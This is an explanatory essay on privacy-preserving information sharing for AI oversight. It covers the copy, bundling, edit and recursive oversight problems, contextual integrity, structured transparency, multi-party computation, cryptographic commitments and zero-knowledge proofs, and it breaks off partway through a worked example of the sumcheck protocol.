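# Privacy-preserving information sharing for AI oversight: how far transparency and confidentiality can be reconciled

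## Why do transparency and confidentiality conflict in AI oversight?

Privacy-preserving information sharing lets one party learn a particular fact from another without learning related secrets. In a secret ballot, for example, everyone learns how many votes each candidate won without learning how any other citizen voted. In AI oversight, overseers seek facts about AI models and the companies that build them, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon or whether a company ran the safety tests it promised. An overseer is anyone outside a developer who checks its AI, such as an evaluator who tests models, an auditor, a regulator, an academic researcher, or an inspector from another country.

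Most of the information overseers need belongs to someone with a reason to withhold it. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) describe this conflict for AI models in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Outside researchers cannot assess a model's biases or harmful behaviour without some access to it. Developers can give everyone access by releasing the model openly, but they may then spread harmful capabilities and lose their intellectual property.

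### The parties and their secrets

Members of the public want to know whether the AI systems they use are safe and fair. Regulators want to know whether a company is obeying the law. Evaluators want to know what a model can do when someone tests its limits, and developers want to know how a competitor got its results. Governments want to know whether another state's AI threatens them, or whether that state is keeping to an agreement. Answering these questions can mean disclosing the same few kinds of secret.

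| Secret | Who protects it | What can happen if it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the numbers that training produces and that make up a model | The developer | Whoever copies the weights has the model, and can adapt it for harm |
| Training methods and data | The developer, and the people or firms whose data it used | Rivals can reproduce the model without paying for the research |
| Users' conversations | The users, and the company that stores the text | Strangers can embarrass, defraud or discriminate against the users |
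| Unpublished test questions | Evaluators | Developers can train on them, and the test then measures memory |
| Hazardous knowledge, such as the steps towards a weapon | Governments, evaluators and developers | Someone can carry out the steps |
| State secrets, such as what a military AI system can do | Governments | An adversary can plan around them |

Almost everyone involved in AI oversight wants some transparency and some secrecy. An evaluator presses a developer for access but keeps its own test questions secret. A government that demands reports from domestic companies may refuse foreign inspectors. Regulators may not even want to hold the data they have a right to see. OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, a submission to a US telecommunications agency by an organisation that builds privacy software, lists being able to oversee AI without managing access to sensitive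 data as a benefit for regulators. It also lists a benefit for platforms, which have a reason to demonstrate facts about their systems if they can do so without giving the systems away.

Overseers also need some of a developer's secrets more than others. Bluemke and colleagues use Solaiman's division of an AI system into the model itself, the components that help outsiders analyse its risks (such as the results of the developer's own tests), and the components that would let them replicate it (such as the training code). The groups overlap, but a rival has most to gain from the training code, and someone checking for bias may have little use for it.

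### Privacy, confidentiality and publication

Privacy concerns persons, while confidentiality concerns what an organisation holds back, usually for commercial or security reasons. People often use the words interchangeably, but the US Supreme Court had to separate them in *FCC v. AT&T*. A trade association representing AT&T's competitors had used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies, to ask for files from an investigation of AT&T by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). AT&T objected, citing an exemption for law enforcement records whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of "personal privacy", and an appeals court accepted that a corporation could have such an interest. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, as the US Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rejects Argument that Corporations Have “Personal Privacy”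 Interests* (2011) recounts. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, in a passage the FCC quotes in its notice of the ruling, that the word "personal" suggests "a type of privacy evocative of human concerns". A different exemption, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, plainly applies to companies.

A developer that refuses to show an auditor its chat logs may be protecting its users' privacy, its own trade secrets, or both. These reasons call for different responses, because a developer can choose to share its trade secrets with an auditor it trusts but has much less standing to waive its users' privacy.

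*FCC v. AT&T* also shows that when anyone can request information under a transparency law, a company's competitors may do so, as AT&T's did. Publication reveals a fact to everyone at once, including rivals and criminals, and cannot be undone. Disclosure to one party, such as a regulator with a duty of secrecy, limits the audience, but the public then learns only what the regulator chooses to pass on and has to trust it about the rest. A developer can therefore be quite open with its overseers while remaining opaque to everyone else.

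### Four ways in which sharing goes wrong

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Trask, Bluemke and colleagues traced conflicts of this kind to three technical problems: copying, bundling and recursive oversight. Bluemke and colleagues later added a fourth, the edit problem.

Once someone shares information, they no longer control what the recipient does with it. The law may punish misuse afterwards, but usually nothing technical prevents it. *Reselling Information* (2020) models a market in which a seller offers information to several buyers, any of whom can resell it. As soon as the first buyer has paid, two parties hold the information and compete to sell it, and the price falls towards zero. Buyers who foresee this will not pay much at the start. The seller can keep a substantial share of the value if it has exclusive rights, or if everyone can commit to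 selling only once.

The result does not carry over directly to AI oversight, because an auditor under contract is not a reseller, but it does show how much a developer risks by relying on the recipient's promise. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), patents, non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law traditionally support such promises, but all three are costly to use and imperfectly enforced.

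Model weights are the clearest AI case. A developer that releases them can no longer verify how others use the model or stop dangerous uses by technical means. Some open licences preserve a right to sue, but Bluemke and colleagues point out that this does not prevent misuse, and the developer may never hear of it. They also cite Seger's objection that a company releasing a model with both peaceful and harmful uses is making a major governance decision for everyone on its own. Giving the weights to a single evaluator carries the same risk on a smaller scale, since one leak is enough to put them beyond the developer's control.

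Trask and colleagues think that nobody can truly solve the copy problem, and that arguably nobody should. OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows* gives the example of digital piracy, which the entertainment industry fought with software that stops a computer from playing files its owner has not bought. Computers work by making copies, so software that prevents copying has to be very invasive, and it gives a central authority control over other people's machines.

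The bundling problem is that a needed fact often comes attached to others. Trask and colleagues give the example of a driver's licence. A customer at a bar has to prove only that they are old enough to enter, but the card also shows the doorman everything else printed on it. Showing him only a cut-out date of birth would hide the rest, but he trusts the date only when he can compare the whole card with the person in front of him. In their other example, an investigator uses surveillance video to find out whether a suspect was in a certain place, but the video also shows many irrelevant things, some of them invasive.

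Facts come in bundles either because the format makes it impossible to separate the relevant part or because that part proves nothing without its context. Trask and colleagues regard bundling as a consequence of copying. This seems right, because the extra details on the licence would do little harm if the doorman could not use them afterwards.

OpenMined's AI example is the algorithms that some courts use in parole and sentencing decisions to predict how likely a person is to violate parole. A defendant or the public wants to know whether the algorithm is fair, but the companies that build these algorithms have two credible reasons for refusing to disclose the details. The workings may be valuable intellectual property, and people who knew them might be able to fool the algorithm. A company with a biased algorithm could give the same reasons, so an outsider cannot tell from the refusal alone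 whether the algorithm is fair.

Some information is bundled together only because a powerful party prefers it that way. OpenMined calls these bundles artificial and gives the example of a website that requires an email address before showing an article. When a developer says it cannot separate the evidence from its trade secrets, an overseer therefore has to check whether that is true.

*Conditional Recall* retells a related problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in markets for information. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once they have inspected it, they already have it. Similarly, an evaluator may not be able to judge whether a withheld document matters until they have read it. This difficulty surfaced in the 2026 dispute over evaluators' reports.

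Recipients can also bundle information themselves after it has been disclosed separately. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, repeats Ruth Gavison's story of a priest at a party who mentions that the first person ever to confess to him admitted a murder. Another guest then says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Neither remark reveals much alone, but anyone who heard both knows who the murderer is. A developer that gives several overseers one harmless fact each runs this risk if anyone combines the answers.

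The **edit problem**, as Bluemke and colleagues define it, is that a recipient cannot tell whether the holder of a piece of information changed it before passing it on. For example, a customer who receives a model after an auditor has approved it cannot know whether it is still the model the auditor examined. Users of a model that runs on the company's own servers have the same problem, because they see only its answers. The 2020 paper does not name the problem separately, but the ability to check where information came from is one of its five properties of a good information flow. Confidentiality makes the edit problem worse. If the auditor had published the approved model, anyone could compare the two versions, but when the model is secret, the customer has only the company's assurance that they match.

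**The recursive oversight problem.** A trusted third party could look at everything and report only what others need to know, but it would then know more than anyone else, could misuse what it knows, and would itself need oversight. OpenMined and, in places, Trask and colleagues call this "recursive enforcement". OpenMined explains it with the example of a student who does research on medical records. The student's supervisor cannot tell what happens to the records on the student's computer, so the supervisor keeps them on their own machine and watches the student work there. The supervisor could now misuse the records, and if the university watches the supervisor, someone has to watch the university.

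A therapy app built on a language model illustrates the conflict. Somebody should check that the model's replies to distressed people meet basic standards. The straightforward way is to read the conversations, but this gives the checker some of the most sensitive text those people have ever written. The problem grows as more developers trust the same overseer, because an evaluator holding the model weights of several competitors would be a more attractive target for thieves than any one of them.

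Political systems have long held overseers accountable through elections and through checks and balances that divide power among several bodies. OpenMined argues that this is harder with data. A file ordinarily sits on one machine, and whoever runs that machine can read it.

### Appropriate flow instead of secrecy

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, where what counts as appropriate depends on the social setting. Privacy and transparency are opposites only if privacy means keeping information from moving, an assumption she rejects. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), an early statement of her theory, she argued that surveillance in public places can violate privacy because it breaks the norms of the setting in which people act. For example, many patients would not mind their doctor sending their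 records to another doctor, but would be unhappy if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company (*Privacy*, in *Bit by Bit*).

In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum describes an information flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (for example, with consent, in confidence, or under a judge's warrant). A judgement that leaves any of them out is ambiguous. A street camera, for instance, changes the terms, because people on the street can see a passer-by looking at them but cannot see who is behind the camera. Defenders of the camera overlook this change when they say that any passer-by could have seen the same people.

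Nissenbaum would also test the norms themselves against the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong hands may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and other people's, so confidentiality serves the purposes of medicine. Those purposes can also favour disclosure. If reporting an infection to public health officials helps contain a disease, the theory may support doing so against the patient's wishes.

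Suppose someone describes an illness to a chatbot, and the developer passes the conversation to an outside evaluator who is looking for bad medical advice. The subject and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient changes, and perhaps the terms do too. Asking whether the evaluator's work serves people who consult chatbots about their health, and what the evaluator may do with the text next, helps more than asking whether the conversation is "private". The second of these questions is about use, which the five parameters leave out. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add it, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can buy another company and so obtain data it could not have received directly. The addition looks essential for oversight, because an advertiser could use the same log to find sick people that an evaluator uses to find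 bad advice.

Contextual integrity is a theory of personal information. Trask and colleagues, and later Bluemke and colleagues, apply its central idea to data and algorithms in general. The idea is useful there for raising the question of who should learn what, and for which purpose. It is less useful for answering that question, because model weights are not about any person and no long-settled custom governs who may inspect them.

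That gap matters because of how contextual integrity handles new technology. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) says the analyst first looks for an older setting that resembles the new one, as scholars once compared search engines to public libraries, and then asks whether any departure from the older norms serves worthwhile ends. Diamantis, a law professor, expects corporations to benefit if courts ever adopt this method, because it is complex and leaves much to argue about, which favours the side with more money and more experience in court. Other critics he cites object that two conscientious analysts can apply the theory to the same facts and reach different conclusions. Nissenbaum's 2019 article partly answers these criticisms by allowing an analyst to map a flow and weigh the interests and purposes without first finding a precedent, but the weighing is still open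 to dispute. Diamantis is making a prediction about judges, and he says that every rival theory may be worse. Still, the same kind of argument could easily arise over AI. A developer might liken an outside evaluator to a consultant it has hired, who owes it confidentiality, while a campaigner might liken the same evaluator to a food inspector, who owes the public a warning.

### Danger in secrecy, danger in disclosure

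The case against secrecy is that it protects bad systems as well as good ones. Trask and colleagues give the example of credit scoring, where lenders often have no duty to reveal their algorithms or input data. Lenders say that disclosure would help applicants to game the score and competitors to copy it, but consumers then have no reason to trust a process they know nothing about. The stakes are higher with more capable systems. If only the developer knows that a model can give real help to someone planning an attack, the decision to release it rests with the developer, who profits from the release.

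Disclosure can cause the harm an overseer is trying to prevent. An evaluator who publishes the exact prompts that drew weapon-making instructions out of a model shows every reader how to get them. Publishing only the test questions may still ruin the test, because developers can train later models on them, either deliberately or by collecting the page along with the rest of the web. A high score would then be weak evidence that a model could handle questions it had never seen. But if the questions stay secret, the developer cannot check that the test was fair and has grounds to dispute a bad result.

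Sources disagree about how much of this conflict is permanent. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, reports a project in which outside researchers got accurate answers from a protected dataset without exposing the individuals in it. It concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to external oversight of AI. One project is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, which also favours the organisation whose software ran the project. In 2020, Trask and colleagues, several of whom worked with OpenMined, made the weaker claim that the barriers are less fundamental than they often appear, and said that the new tools would have to work alongside law and social pressure.

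## Must each gain in transparency cost an equal amount of confidentiality?

Many people assume that an overseer can learn more only if a developer gives up an equal amount of secrecy. OpenMined's *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity* describes this as the assumption that transparency and privacy are "inversely proportional", so the more data people reveal, the less privacy they have. If that were right, developers and regulators could only argue about who should give way.

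OpenMined rejects the view that each gain in transparency requires an equal loss of confidentiality, and so do some lawyers. In a 2025 comment on the European Union's AI Act, published by the University of Oxford's law faculty (Oxford Law Blogs (2025)), one lawyer dismisses the "false binary" of transparency and secrecy. The lawyer objects that the Act lets companies use trade secrecy to obstruct regulators, and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. Regulators would still see the secrets but would have a duty to keep them. Trask and colleagues go further and claim that the overseer often does not need to see the secrets at all.

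### The argument

Their case has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An overseer needs the answer to a question, not the data behind the answer.
2. Someone can often compute the answer, and show that it is correct, without handing over the data.
3. Better methods can therefore tell overseers more without exposing more of a developer's secrets.

In *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Trask (2023) argues that the danger in outside research comes less from the answer than from "collateral information leakage", meaning the trade secrets and personal data that a researcher sees while finding it. He compares two ways of looking for drugs at the entrance to a public venue. A guard who searches every bag sees everything people have packed, whereas a trained dog reacts only to the drugs. The dog gives the venue the information it wants with almost no loss of privacy.

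Trask's AI example is a researcher studying whether an AI system is linked to mental health problems among its users. The researcher would need the company's records of how the system behaves and health records from a body such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Neither organisation can release its records. Trask argues that the researcher could, in theory, propose a computation that runs across both sets of records where they are, and receive only the result. The company would then have to decide, in Trask's words, "Should this question be answered?" rather than whether to trust the researcher with its data.

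This is plausible for the questions Trask has in mind, which are statistical and concern large groups. He acknowledges in a footnote that individuals are harder to hide when a platform has few users. A developer testing an unreleased model on a few dozen employees would have this problem. Some overseers, such as accident investigators, may also have to read the logs before they know what to ask.

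### The frontier

On a chart with confidentiality on the horizontal axis and transparency on the vertical axis, each way of overseeing a developer is a point. Handing over every file is at the top left, and refusing all access is at the bottom right. Compromises lie in between, such as letting an inspector read selected files in a locked room. Some compromises are wasteful, because another method would give the overseer just as much transparency and expose less. The best available points form a curve that slopes down from left to right, which economists call a Pareto frontier. From a point on the curve, gaining transparency requires giving up some confidentiality.

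A new method can move the curve outwards. OpenMined illustrates this with two charts in *Society Runs on Information Flows*. The first shows a point on the curve with a lot of privacy and little transparency. In the second, new technology has pushed the curve outwards and the point has moved straight up, giving the same privacy and much more transparency. A developer could instead move to the right and use the gain for more confidentiality, so better tools do not guarantee that overseers learn more.

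OpenMined also predicts that governments "won't have to choose" between their citizens' privacy and national security, but the charts do not support this. The new curve slopes down like the old one, so people still have to choose, although they have better options. The curve also may not move everywhere. If an overseer can answer a question only by reading all of a developer's training code, a method for answering narrower questions does not help.

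### Measuring what an answer reveals

Neither axis has a unit, so the chart cannot show whether a gain in transparency costs an *equal* amount of confidentiality. Information theory offers one possible unit, the bit. If all possibilities are equally likely, an answer that rules out half of them provides one bit of information.

Suppose a law limits how much computing power (compute) developers may use to train a model, and one developer's figure is equally likely to be any of 1,024 levels. Halving 1,024 possibilities ten times leaves one, so a developer that discloses its exact level reveals 10 bits. But a regulator that only enforces the limit can ask a narrower question: "Is it under the limit?" If *p* is the probability of a "yes", the answer reveals on average

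−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

This is never more than 1 bit, and it reaches 1 only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If "yes" was 90% likely, the average is about 0.47 bits, because the regulator usually hears what it already expected. But in that case the two answers reveal very different amounts.

| What the regulator learns | Levels still possible | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|
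| The exact level | 1 | 10 |
| "Yes" or "no", when each was 50% likely | 512 | 1 |
| "Yes", when it was 90% likely | About 922 | About 0.15 |
| "No", when it was 10% likely | About 102 | About 3.3 |

A developer reveals very little unless it breaks the limit, in which case it reveals much more. That seems appropriate for a compliance check.

This protection disappears if the regulator can keep asking questions. It could first ask whether the level is 512 or lower, then ask about the midpoint of whichever half remains, and so on. Ten answers would identify the exact level. A rule that allows only yes-or-no questions therefore protects very little unless it also limits the total number asked by all overseers who might share their answers.

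The one-for-one view is partly right if information is measured in bits, because every bit the regulator learns is one the developer no longer keeps from it, whatever the method. But the yes-or-no question keeps the other nine or so bits confidential, and the regulator did not need them.

The number of bits disclosed does not measure the harm done, though. OpenMined points out that if someone who always buys bread suddenly stops, a stranger who notices might guess that they have diabetes. Whether a person still buys bread is at most one bit. Similarly, a rival might pay more to know whether a developer's new training method worked, which is also one bit, than to read thousands of pages of its routine logs. And a developer that has kept to a compute limit may be happy for everyone to know it. There is therefore no reason to expect a fact's value to an overseer to equal the damage its disclosure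 does to the developer.

### Five properties of an information flow

Trask and colleagues use the term **structured transparency** for arranging an information flow so that specified parties learn specified facts, at specified times and for specified uses, and nothing more. They divide this aim into five properties, which they illustrate with the example of a mailed letter. The last column of the table applies each property to the compute limit.

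| Property | What it guarantees | In the letter | In a check on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the data cannot see it | The envelope stops postal workers from reading the letter | Whoever runs the check cannot see the developer's figure |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the result to the data | The writer leaves sensitive facts out | The regulator cannot work out the figure from the answers |
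| Input verification | The recipient can check that the data came from the claimed source or has a claimed property | The signature | The regulator can check that the figure came from real training records |
| Output verification | The recipient can check that the agreed computation was the one performed | The wax seal, which shows that nobody has tampered with the letter | The regulator can check that the program used the legal limit and not some other number |
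| Flow governance | Rules and controls decide who may change the flow or its uses | A safe with a combination that only the recipient knows | Neither side can add questions without the other's consent |

Input privacy and output privacy are easy to confuse. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* gives the example of a postman who delivers a letter to his own mother, who then reads it aloud to him. He learns what it says, but the envelope still provided input privacy, because it kept the letter private until he delivered it. Output privacy concerns what people can learn from the letter after that.

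Statistics can leak private information in the same way. In another of OpenMined's examples, a teacher works out that the average age of 1,000 students is 27 without seeing anybody's age. The teacher then repeats the survey without one student, and the average falls to 26.98. Multiplying each average by the number of students and subtracting the totals shows that the missing student is about 47. (OpenMined gives the age as 20, but its own figures imply 47.) Both surveys had perfect input privacy, but together they revealed one person's age. Several researchers studying the same data can cause a similar leak if they pool their results, even if each stays within a limit.

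The letter is less helpful for the other three properties. Posting a letter involves hardly any computation, so the signature and the seal do similar jobs, and Trask and colleagues accept that the difference between the two kinds of verification can disappear in such cases. The difference is obvious in an AI evaluation, where a developer could use the wrong model or run the wrong test. The safe is also a poor analogy for governance in oversight because it gives one party sole control. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* describes arrangements that would suit oversight better, such as giving every party a veto or letting any group above an agreed size authorise a change.

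Not every information flow needs all five properties. Trask and colleagues discuss smart electricity meters, whose readings can show when people are at home and even which television channel they are watching. They think privacy and governance are enough for the meters, because nobody has a reason to falsify the readings. For credit scoring they add both kinds of verification, so that lenders can trust data supplied directly by consumers, and auditors can test whether the scores are fair. AI oversight is more like credit scoring, because a developer can profit from a false answer.

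### Three kinds of flow

How hard it is to provide these properties depends on what the flow has to do. Trask and colleagues describe three kinds of flow, starting with the simplest.

In a messaging flow, one party sends a fact to another, as when a developer reports its compute figure to a regulator. The regulator must be able to trust the figure, and nothing else should leak. Sealed envelopes and encrypted messages already solve much of this problem, but they cannot separate the fact from others bundled with it.

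In a service flow, an outside party processes someone's data and returns the result to them, as when a chatbot explains a person's medical report. Ordinarily the provider has to be able to see the data, whether it is a chatbot company, a doctor or a film recommendation service. Trask and colleagues expect that this will change as methods of computing on hidden data improve, and that companies will then find it harder to claim they need a copy of people's data to serve them.

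In an aggregation flow, the party that collects the data wants to learn something from it. That might be a general trend, such as how often several companies' chatbots give dangerous medical advice, or a single rare case, such as a user planning an attack. Aggregation has all the difficulties of a service flow, and the other parties also want to limit what the collector learns. Much AI oversight takes this form. Trends are much easier to study privately than rare cases, because a method that hides each individual within a crowd also hides the person an investigator is trying to find.

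### What cryptographers have proved

The claim that people can compute an answer without pooling their data has mathematical support. In the 1980s the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the problem of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much money they have. In *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Goldreich (1998) credits the first general theorem for two parties to Yao, and the theorem for many parties to his own work with Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson. Goldreich wrote the manuscript to supply full proofs of these results, which he says were still unavailable more than ten years after they were announced.

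*How to Play Any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) begins with an easy solution that relies on a trusted outsider. Each party tells the outsider its secret, and the outsider works out the answer and announces only that. The paper then shows that the parties can achieve the same thing by exchanging messages among themselves. The exchange is private in a strict sense: dishonest parties can work out nothing from it that they could not have worked out from the answer and their own secrets. If the parties add up their numbers, for example, each learns the total of the others' numbers and essentially nothing more.

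The theorem applies to anything a computer can calculate in a reasonable time. It therefore suggests a way around the recursive oversight problem, since nobody has to see everything. But it applies only to questions that someone can write as a program, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit, and not to questions like whether a company takes safety seriously.

The theorem also assumes that trapdoor functions exist, which has not been proven. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret piece of information. Much everyday encryption relies on similar assumptions, so this is probably not the main worry for overseers.

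The conditions about honesty are more of a problem. Some dishonest parties follow the instructions but analyse the messages they receive to try to learn secrets, and the method works however many of them there are. Others break the instructions, and the full guarantee then holds only if most parties are honest. AI oversight often involves two parties, a developer and an overseer, so if one cheats there is no honest majority. *Security, Fault-Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* gives the intuition for this limit. A safe method must never let a minority work out anyone's secret, so an honest minority does not know enough to carry on without the cheats.

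Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson explain in *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem* that a weaker guarantee still holds when half or more of the parties cheat. The cheats can stop the calculation and leave everyone else without an answer, but the others will detect this, and the cheats can do no further damage. A regulator could treat a calculation that a developer has stopped as a failed check, which would remove most of the developer's reason for stopping it.

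The method cannot guarantee that the parties enter true information. If a millionaire lies about his fortune or a developer lies about its compute, the method will still calculate correctly from what was entered, but the answer will be wrong. The theorem also shows only that such calculations are possible, not that they are practical. When Trask and colleagues wrote in 2020, the field still lacked the general-purpose software it needed for widespread use.

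### What better methods cannot remove

Even a perfect method reveals the answer, so a developer must give up at least that much. Goldreich and colleagues point out that if the parties agree on a calculation that returns everyone's secrets, the method meets their definition of privacy while hiding nothing. Less obvious choices can have the same effect. If two developers calculate the average of their safety budgets, each can double the average and subtract its own budget to learn the other's. What developers reveal therefore depends heavily on who chooses the questions, and Trask offers no rule for deciding which ones deserve an answer.

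Verification is a more serious difficulty, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that it is in tension with privacy. The doorman who wants to see the whole driver's licence is relying on what OpenMined calls "internal consistency", the way genuine facts fit together. People can fake this consistency with enough effort, and checking it requires them to reveal much more than the fact in question.

A digital signature can let someone verify a fact without seeing other private information, provided a trusted body already knows the fact. A licensing office could sign the statement "this person is over 18", and a doorman could check the signature without seeing a name or date of birth. Trask and colleagues think such tools largely eliminate the trade-off between privacy and verification in these cases.

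AI developers have no equivalent of a licensing office for most of what overseers want to know. If only the developer knows how much compute it used, its signature proves only that the developer made the claim. Someone or something else, such as an auditor, a cloud company or tamper-resistant hardware, has to have monitored the training. "You cannot invent trust out of nowhere," as OpenMined puts it, although it thinks a small amount of trust can spread through a community. This is the weakest part of the argument for AI oversight, because the theorems give good reason to believe an overseer can receive an answer without the data, but whether the overseer should believe that answer depends on whether somebody has checked the inputs.

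Trask and colleagues concede that the copy problem remains. Input privacy reduces it, because nobody can copy data they never see, but the recipient can still copy the answer. If an overseer learns that an unreleased model can help people make weapons, cryptography cannot stop an official from telling a journalist. Contracts, laws and professional duties still have to protect the answer.

### From data privacy to AI governance

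The 2020 paper was mainly about personal data. In 2023 Bluemke and colleagues applied its framework to AI governance and proposed five uses. They tested none of these, but pointed to a project that was preparing to let outside researchers audit recommendation algorithms at Twitter and Microsoft.

The proposal closest to existing practice is to let outside researchers test a model without releasing it. Researchers would send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software use the model while the weights stay with the developer. The developer could set rules for its use and withdraw access if the model turned out to have harmful capabilities. Bluemke and colleagues overstate the case when they write that API access "solves the copy and bundling problems", since they also mention that an owner might need encryption to stop users from reverse engineering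 the model from its outputs. They would add input verification, so that the developer could prove which version the researchers had tested, and output verification, so that it could prove it had not altered the researchers' code.

They also propose a public registry of audited models to address the edit problem. The developer of an education app could then check that its language model is the version auditors approved for use with children, instead of relying on the supplier's word. For therapy apps and other sensitive uses, they suggest methods that would let a model's owner monitor the quality of its replies without learning anything about a particular user.

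Several parties could also govern a model together. Organisations that pool their data might let a developer use it only if the developer agrees to share information about safety problems and accidents. They would want each report to be anonymous but verifiably genuine. Bluemke and colleagues illustrate the need with Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users posted many screenshots of the chatbot's strange behaviour on Twitter, some of them fake, which made it harder to see what was really wrong. A system that could prove that a report came from, say, a real employee of a company, without revealing which one, would provide the privacy and verification that the screenshots lacked.

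The fifth use builds on a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for "regulatory markets". Bluemke and colleagues imagine interest groups submitting tests to a digital network. The tests would run on the developer's own systems, and only the results would go back to the groups. Developers often make small changes to their models, and the network could quickly retest a model after each one.

These uses depend on one another. A registry, for instance, needs audits to record. Bluemke and colleagues therefore want the tools to work together and to use open standards, as the internet does. They worry that companies will rush to build incompatible auditing software, and that a single company might effectively own the system everyone uses to govern AI.

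OpenMined has since run trials with several companies, including the video platform Dailymotion and the AI developer Anthropic. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) conclude, much like the case study on the UK government's website, that owners of AI models no longer have "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. But they also report that in every deployment so far, the owner could approve or reject each research question, so a company can still refuse to answer, however well the technology would protect its secrets. Beers and Toner therefore suggest legislation that would require companies to comply with important research.

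## How can a fact be checked without showing the data behind it?

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its chatbot still runs the model that an auditor approved in March. The regulator could check by taking a copy of the weights, but it would then hold the developer's most valuable secret. Cryptographers and chip makers have found several ways to check such claims without a copy. The regulator still has to trust something, such as a mathematical assumption or a chip manufacturer, and the overhead varies widely between methods. Running a large model inside protected hardware can add a few per cent overhead, while proving mathematically that the model ran correctly can take fifty times as long as running it.

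### Commitments and signatures

A **cryptographic commitment** fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The simplest kind uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one. The developer could publish the fingerprint of the approved weights in March. Anyone who later obtained the weights, for example under a court order, could recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matched.

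A good commitment is *binding*, meaning the developer cannot change the data afterwards, and *hiding*, meaning nobody can work out the data from the commitment. A bare fingerprint does not always hide the data. If a developer had between 0 and 99 safety incidents last year and published a fingerprint of the number, a rival could compute the fingerprints of all hundred possibilities and find the one that matched. Developers avoid this by attaching a long random number to the data before computing the fingerprint, and keeping that number secret until they open the commitment.

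A developer can also use a Merkle tree to reveal only part of the data behind a commitment. It splits the data into blocks and computes a fingerprint for each. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until one remains, which it publishes. To show that a block was in the original data, the developer reveals that block and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level of the tree below the top. With 1,024 blocks, it reveals ten fingerprints and keeps the other 1,023 blocks secret.

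A **digital signature** shows who made a statement. The signer creates it with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In 2020, Trask and colleagues thought that tools for verifying inputs were perhaps the most promising and least used part of structured transparency. These tools already worked well at scale for simple messages, but few people knew about them or had convenient software for using them.

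Commitments and signatures both provide input verification, and they can take very little computing time. In experiments in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to the full record of a language model's calculation took 5.8 milliseconds. Neither technique shows that the data is true, but a commitment makes lying harder to keep up. A dishonest developer that commits to its logs every day during training has to invent them before it knows what a regulator will ask.

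### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a commitment alone, the regulator can check the weights only once it has them. A **zero-knowledge proof** removes that limit by showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else.

The usual classroom example has a colour-blind man holding two balls that look identical to him. A friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He wants proof, but she does not want to tell him which is which. He puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or does not, brings them out again and asks her whether he swapped them. They repeat this many times. The exchange has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

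- *Completeness*: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the other party. The friend can see the colours, so she always answers correctly.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, a dishonest prover almost always fails. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.
- *Zero knowledge*: the other party learns nothing except that the statement is true. The man already knew each time whether he had swapped the balls, so he could have written out the whole conversation without her.

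Cryptographers formally define a proof as zero-knowledge if the person checking it could have produced an equally convincing record of the exchange without the prover's help.

### Proving what a model did

In AI oversight, the statement to be proved might be "the model I committed to in March, given this question, produces this answer". A proof would let a customer confirm that the answer came from the approved version without seeing the model's weights, which would solve the edit problem for a secret model.

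To produce the proof, the developer first commits to the weights and rewrites the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers. It then runs the model, records every intermediate value, and proves that the values satisfy the equations. For steps that are awkward to write as equations, the developer lists every permitted input-output pair in a table and proves that each pair it used is in the table.

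Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, where each entry in the result is a long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the method that many provers use to check such sums, the **sumcheck protocol**. A tiny version shows how it works. Take the formula

*f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*

and suppose the developer claims that its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 15.

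1. The developer adds *f*(*x*, 0) and *f*(*x*, 1) and sends the regulator the result, 5 + 5*x*. The regulator checks that this gives 5 when *x* is 0 and 10 when *x* is 1, which add up to 15.
2. The regulator picks a random value for *x*, say 4. The developer's formula gives 25, so the developer now has to show that *f*(4, 0) and *f*(4, 1) add up to 25.
3. The developer sends *f*(4, *y*), which is 9 + 7*y*. The regulator checks that this gives 9 and 16, which add up to 25.
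4. The regulator picks a random value for *y*, say 3. The new formula gives 30. The regulator calculates *f*(4, 3) from the original formula and also gets 30, so it accepts the claim.

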